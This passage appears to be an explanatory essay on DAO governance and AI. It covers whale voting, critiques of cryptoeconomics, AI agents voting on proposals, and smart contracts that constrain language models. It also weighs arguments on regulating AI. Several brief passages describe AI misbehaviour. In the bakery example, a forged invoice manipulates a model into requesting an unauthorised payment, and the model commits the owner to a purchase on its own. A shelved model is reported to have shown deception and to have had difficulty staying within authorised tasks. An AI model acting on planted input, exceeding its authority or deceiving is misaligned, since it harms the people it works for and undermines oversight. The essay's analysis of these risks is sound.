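Han, Lee and Li also built a model of a large holder, or "whale", who wants to pass a proposal that benefits the whale and harms everyone else. But the proposal also lowers the value of the whale's own tokens, and the whale may have to buy more tokens to win, which gets disproportionately expensive as the purchase grows.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, all the tokens together are worth $100 million, the proposal would destroy 20% of that value, and the whale needs half the votes. Buying an extra share *s* of the tokens costs the whale $100 million × s² in fees and higher prices.

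- With 10% of the tokens, the whale loses $2 million on its holding and pays $16 million to acquire another 40%, for a total of $18 million.
- With 40%, it loses $8 million and pays $1 million, for a total of $9 million.
- With 60%, it has nothing to buy but loses $12 million.

The whale with 40% needs the smallest private gain for the proposal to be worthwhile. Medium-sized whales are the most dangerous because they can win cheaply without bearing most of the damage.

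The data fit this pattern. Han, Lee and Li measured concentration by adding up the squares of the voters' shares, which gives 1 if one person casts every vote and 0.33 if three people cast a third each. The average was 0.32. They then compared concentration with the following week's growth in the assets that users had deposited. Growth was lower where votes were more concentrated, though the effect faded at very high concentrations. They report that a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration goes with weekly growth 3.9 percentage points lower. That figure leaves out the part of their equation that makes the effect fade. With that part included, the drop at average concentration is about 2 points.

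To better test for cause and effect, they looked at DAOs that had given away tokens, which spread the votes more widely, and found a similar pattern. This strengthens the evidence, but giveaways can also attract users directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of concentration.

In the model, trading costs protect small holders by making it expensive for a whale to buy a majority and sell out afterwards. This is awkward for Potts and his colleagues, who expect blockchains to improve collective choice by lowering transaction costs. The data again fit the model. When concentration was low, DAOs whose tokens were harder to trade grew faster. DAOs that used staking, which includes locking tokens for votes, grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week than the others. Lower trading costs may still help people express strong preferences, but they also make it easier to buy control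 briefly.

Curve pioneered the locking model, but a market later developed that lets people pay for votes without locking tokens themselves. The growth figures therefore don't show that vote markets are harmless, or that they cancel the benefits of locking. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare locking DAOs with and without a market like Votium.

### Does paying for votes crowd out politics?

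In *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* (2022), Nathan Schneider objects to the whole approach. Cryptoeconomics combines cryptography with financial rewards and penalties to guide people's behaviour. Schneider interviewed participants in 13 projects and took part in several DAOs. He admires much of what they have built but thinks economic incentives are too narrow a basis for governance. Following Hannah Arendt, he understands politics as public speech about the common good, and he fears that a system of incentives leaves little room for it.

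His example is Kleros, a blockchain court that had to settle a betting market on whether Joe Biden would win the 2020 US presidential election. Jurors staked tokens to take part and earned a reward if they voted with the winning side, so each had a reason to guess what the others would choose. They reached the right answer, but without deliberating or seeking a common good together.

Schneider also objects that allocating votes by wealth can make the wealthy more powerful, and that a DAO may ignore harm to people who hold no tokens. His main example of such harm is Bitcoin's energy use. Governments can tax a polluting company or force it to disclose what it does, but a system that relies on incentives "all the way down" has nobody who can do either.

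Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, shares part of this worry. In a 2018 text that Schneider quotes, he wrote that "plutocracy is still bad", and he later called for ways to decide who belongs to a community other than counting tokens. But his answer in 2018 was still cryptoeconomics, which aims to reduce people's need to trust each other by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour. Schneider concedes that this allows strangers with different aims to cooperate under rules that seem to favour nobody. The two disagree about whether better incentives can cure plutocracy or whether markets need political institutions around them.

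Thousands of addresses vote on Curve when there is money to earn, and a couple of dozen when there isn't. This fits Schneider's argument, but unpaid votes draw few people in other DAOs too, so the payments may have added voters to one kind of ballot without driving them away from another. A defender of the exchange view could reply that politicians also bargain, and that talk of the common good often hides it. This is a fair point about politicians, but it doesn't address the problem that people outside a DAO have no vote to trade.

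Schneider wants to keep the markets and put democratic rules around them. The Graph, a service for searching blockchain data, partly does this through a council that represents its main groups of participants. In March 2021, 99.72% of the tokens cast in a Snapshot poll supported a technical change that could have favoured one group over others. The council delayed the change while it considered the groups' concerns, then adopted it on the understanding that further proposals could address them.

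## What do Potts and his colleagues propose for AI?

Potts has written about AI with different co-authors at different times, but none of these texts proposes governing AI by blockchain vote. In the work on cryptodemocracy, software votes on behalf of citizens, on whatever citizens vote about. In the 2023 paper on generative AI, users write smart contracts that limit what a language model can do, without any voting. In the 2025 essay, Potts argues that people should govern AI from within because regulation will fail, but he doesn't propose a vote.

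### Software that votes for citizens

The software agents that Allen and colleagues imagined in 2017 would follow preferences that citizens had entered in advance. A language model can attempt the harder task of reading an unfamiliar proposal and working out how a citizen would want to vote on it.

In *DAO-AI* (2025), Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. For each proposal, their system gathered the text, the forum discussion, the progress of the voting and the results of similar proposals, and the model then chose an option. It picked the winner 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats this as a sign that language models can already approximate the median voter.

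But most of these proposals were easy to predict, since the winning option had 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60% or less, the model picked the winner 54% of the time. The model also didn't represent an owner, because it was told to choose whatever would most help the organisation's long-term growth. There is little sign that it chose better than people did. Depending on the type of proposal, the DAO's token rose in price after 32% to 52% of the model's choices, compared with 46% to 48% of the DAOs' actual decisions.

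A live trial at Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, came closer to the original idea. In September 2024, its DAO lent 7 million of its ARB tokens for a year to a project that let small holders vote with a share of them. The project's operator, Event Horizon, had expected a few thousand voters but attracted 10 to 15 per proposal in the first six months. Users said they liked the extra voting power but didn't have time to read proposals and follow the arguments, so the operator offered them AI agents. An owner answers questions for less than two minutes, and the agent then reads the proposals and the forum and votes. Owners can see how their agent will vote and step in. Within two weeks, there were more than 150 agents.

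Event Horizon argued that it doesn't matter who presses the button if the vote expresses the user's will, and that 10,000 agents with 90% accuracy would be better than 10 people voting by hand. The 90% was hypothetical, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 owners support a proposal. If each agent has an independent 10% chance of error, the mistakes mostly cancel out and the proposal still gets about 5,160 votes. But if all the agents run on one model that wrongly classifies the proposal as harmful, the errors may occur only among the supporters' agents. If 10% of those agents vote against it by mistake, the proposal gets 4,680 votes and fails.

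The DAO's members were not persuaded. Some objected that they had lent the tokens to bring in more people and had never approved a switch to AI. The vote on *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* returned 6.9 million ARB to the treasury and left the project with 100,000. According to the proposal's forum thread, even the pool's own voters backed the cut, with 189 votes for it and 25 for leaving the loan alone. Each agent had been voting with about 43,000 ARB. The remaining 100,000, split among 150 agents, gave each less than 700.

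In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves reports that the loan lapsed around September 2025 and the DAO didn't renew it. He concludes that the number of voters per proposal had risen without a matching rise in human participation. AI delegates are still rare elsewhere. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains, and only 10 described agents that take part in governance.

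### Smart contracts around language models

Berg, Davidson and Potts had a different worry in *Institutions to constrain chaotic robots* (2023). They consider language models too unpredictable to trust even with modest office tasks such as email. Their solution, as summarised in Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain ‘chaotic robots’*, is a "smart contract wrapped LLM". The model proposes an action, and a contract written by the model's users allows or blocks it.

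Suppose a bakery uses a language model to order supplies. The owner puts money into a smart contract with two rules: it may pay only approved suppliers, and no payment may exceed $100. The model decides what to buy and sends the contract a payment request. Several things could then go wrong:

- A forged invoice convinces the model that the bakery owes $5,000 to a company it has never dealt with. The contract blocks the payment, which breaks both rules.
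- The model misreads the stock list and orders $90 of salt from an approved supplier when the bakery needs flour. The contract pays.
- The model gets stuck and requests the same $100 payment fifty times. The contract pays out $5,000, because the owner didn't think to set a daily limit.
- The model emails a supplier and promises to buy a $5,000 oven. The contract does nothing, because no payment request has reached it.

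The owner can stop the repeated payments by adding a rule. The salt order is harder to prevent, because the contract checks the price and the supplier but not whether the order makes sense. The email is a problem for the whole approach, which controls only the actions that pass through a contract. The owner can force payments through a contract as long as the model has no other access to money, such as a company credit card. It is much less clear how a contract could check a conversation, where the harm may come from what the model tells someone.

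A bank could put similar limits on a debit card. A blockchain is more useful when the parties don't trust the same intermediary, for example when one firm's AI agent hires another's and neither firm wants the other to be able to change the rules. Berg, Davidson and Potts also prefer contracts to a regulator because contracts give officials no discretion to abuse. However, this also removes the discretion that someone might have used to question the salt.

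They offer this as a practical measure that doesn't require thinking about AI safety on a "civilisational timescale", and on those terms it is sensible. But it would do little to stop a model from helping someone write malicious software, because the person misusing the model would also write the contract.

### Why Potts thinks regulation will fail

Potts (2025), in *Governing Hyperobjects*, takes on the larger question of how society should control AI as a whole. He borrows the term "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who uses it for things so widely spread in time and space that nobody can observe them whole or from outside. Morton's main example is global warming. Potts also distinguishes regulation, which is control imposed from outside a system, from governance, which is rule-making by those within it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

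1. A regulator needs a position outside the system and a model of how the system works. Potts's example is a central bank, which compares inflation with a target and adjusts interest rates.
2. A hyperobject allows neither. People live inside it and see only parts of it, and the only reliable way to find out what it will do is to let it run.
3. AI is a hyperobject. It is spread over countless machines, it draws on the whole of digital culture, and each user meets only a fragment of it.
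4. Regulators would have to make AI legible to the state, write limits on what AI systems and people may do, and enforce them. Each step is therefore "doomed to failure".
5. AI systems increasingly act as participants in society, so people should govern AI from within, together with the machines. The tools for this include smart contracts, shared resources that their users manage as a commons, and "contribution systems", which reward people for work on common projects.

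The central bank is an awkward example for his argument. An economy is also enormous, nobody sees the whole of it, and the bank is inside it. The bank's models are often wrong, yet it still influences inflation. If a central bank can do this with an imperfect model and from inside the system, the first premise is too strong.

Morton's own examples of hyperobjects raise a similar problem. A passage that Potts quotes includes all the plutonium on Earth among them. But governments keep inventories of plutonium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check many of them. They can do this without grasping plutonium as a hyperobject because they count it in particular buildings.

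Potts also concedes that people can easily target, contain and regulate any particular AI system as an ordinary object. In his view, AI is a hyperobject only as a worldwide, evolving phenomenon. But laws usually apply to particular things, such as a company, a product or a data centre, and by his own account these can be regulated. To justify "doomed to failure", he would need to show that the serious dangers come from AI systems in combination and that rules for each system would miss them. That could be true of some dangers, such as many trading agents reacting to one another, but he doesn't show that it is true of most.

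### A few companies and many copies

How far AI resembles a hyperobject depends partly on who has the models. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training them takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so a regulator can target frontier AI development fairly easily.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit Potts's description much better. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Once people have copied a model onto thousands of computers, no government can recall it, and users can often strip out its safeguards. A regulator can therefore control a new capability most easily in the months before an open-weight model has it too. This limits what regulation can do, but it is more a reason to regulate the leading developers early than to give up.

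One event in late 2026 bears on whether outsiders can make AI legible and hold it back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. As Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company's safety chief said that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. So testers could learn enough about a frontier model to find a serious fault, and one organisation could keep it off the market. But the testers worked for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company forced it to shelve the model.

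In the other event, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors would have something like the outside view that Potts thinks is unavailable. However, the agreement puts voluntary commitments into practice, so it can't show that a government could impose an audit on a company that refused. The two events count against his claim that AI can't be made legible, but they do little to answer his doubts about enforcement.

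Some people who share Potts's preference for decentralised order still see a role for the state. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, also draw on economic arguments for coordination without central control. They recommend soft law and private governance, supported by a federalist structure of government, partly because spontaneous order can be harmful and AI can strengthen conspiracy networks and violent militias. Such groups also make their own rules, which is a problem for anyone who relies on self-governance alone.

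### What is a contribution system?

*Design Principles for Contribution Systems* (Rennie and Potts, 2026) gives the fullest account of the institution that Potts recommends. A contribution system records people's work on a shared project in a form that computers can read, puts a value on it, and updates that value as the project develops. Rennie and Potts studied four cases, including Protocol Guild, which shares donations among people who maintain Ethereum's core software.

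For example, three people might build a free medical dataset for training AI models. A donor gives $1,000, and the system values the three contributions at 50%, 30% and 20%, so the contributors receive $500, $300 and $200. A year later, developers are relying mostly on the third person's corrections, so the system changes the shares to 30%, 20% and 50% and divides the next $1,000 accordingly. This requires the system to track which later work depends on which earlier work.

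Rennie and Potts build on Terence Kealey and Martin Ricketts's theory of "contribution goods", which benefit only those who take part. By contrast, a public good such as street lighting benefits everyone, so people are tempted to let others pay for it. A project that produces a contribution good needs enough contributors before joining is worthwhile. Reaching this critical mass is one of the main problems Rennie and Potts identify, and they call for more research to test their design principles.

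Such a system could help fund open datasets, safety tools or even a shared model. It rewards work, but controlling AI also requires someone who can stop a dangerous project. If contributors earn more as more people use a model, they may be the least likely to want it withdrawn. Whoever decides how the system values contributions, possibly with help from AI, would also have considerable power.

### Who would have a say?

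Potts writes of "community-driven" rules but doesn't specify who belongs to the community. If token holders set the rules, a few large holders would probably dominate, as they do in most DAOs. If contributors set them, the people who built the medical dataset would have a say, but a patient misdiagnosed by a model would not.

Other researchers have gone further towards putting DAOs in charge of AI. In *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) propose that DAOs own and govern the energy supplies, sensors, computers, models and robots that make up an automated system, with people overseeing the machines. They list centralisation and failed incentives among the risks. There is little evidence on how such arrangements perform. In *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compare DAOs and companies as governors of the protocols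 that AI agents use, and describe the subject as "empirically underexamined".

Members of the public have already voted on how an AI model should behave, without a blockchain. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose statements and vote on other people's, but they could not buy extra votes. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the staff's, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

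The experiment settled who could take part, but Anthropic still decided what to do with the result. Its model card for Claude 3 (2024) mentions one principle taken from the project, on respect for disability rights. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for model behaviour, but it also kept the final decision on which of their suggestions to adopt.

A blockchain wouldn't easily change that. A smart contract could withhold money unless a company followed the result of a vote, but it couldn't retrain the company's model. Voters could force the retraining only if they controlled the model themselves or a law bound the company to the result.

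### Should code or an AI agent be in charge?

Potts and his colleagues rely on code because it applies the same rule every time. Nathan Schneider, the critic of cryptoeconomics, used to agree with them about relying on code, though not about building markets on it. With collaborators, he proposed "modular politics", in which an online community would assemble its own government from software modules, such as a referendum or a randomly chosen jury. Predictable code underneath the modules would carry out the community's decisions, so that whoever ran the server couldn't ignore them.

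In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider now doubts this approach. Modular systems have proved hard to build, and people have hacked and gamed the DAOs that use them. Clear rules encourage people to obey the letter and violate the spirit, while complicated rules favour experts. He wonders how many people intuitively understand quadratic voting. He suggests, reluctantly, that a community could write a constitution in ordinary language and have an AI agent with administrator powers carry it out. He draws partly on the constitution Anthropic now uses for Claude, an essay of nearly 30,000 words. The community's constitution could still require votes, and a large enough majority could overrule the agent.

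Schneider writes about online communities, where a bad decision might lock someone out of a chat group, so his idea doesn't transfer directly to the control of frontier AI. But it reverses the design of Berg, Davidson and Potts, who use fixed code to constrain an unpredictable model, by putting such a model in charge of fixed procedures. In the bakery, his kind of agent might recognize that $90 of salt is more than anyone needs, but it might also accept the forged invoice and pay the $5,000.
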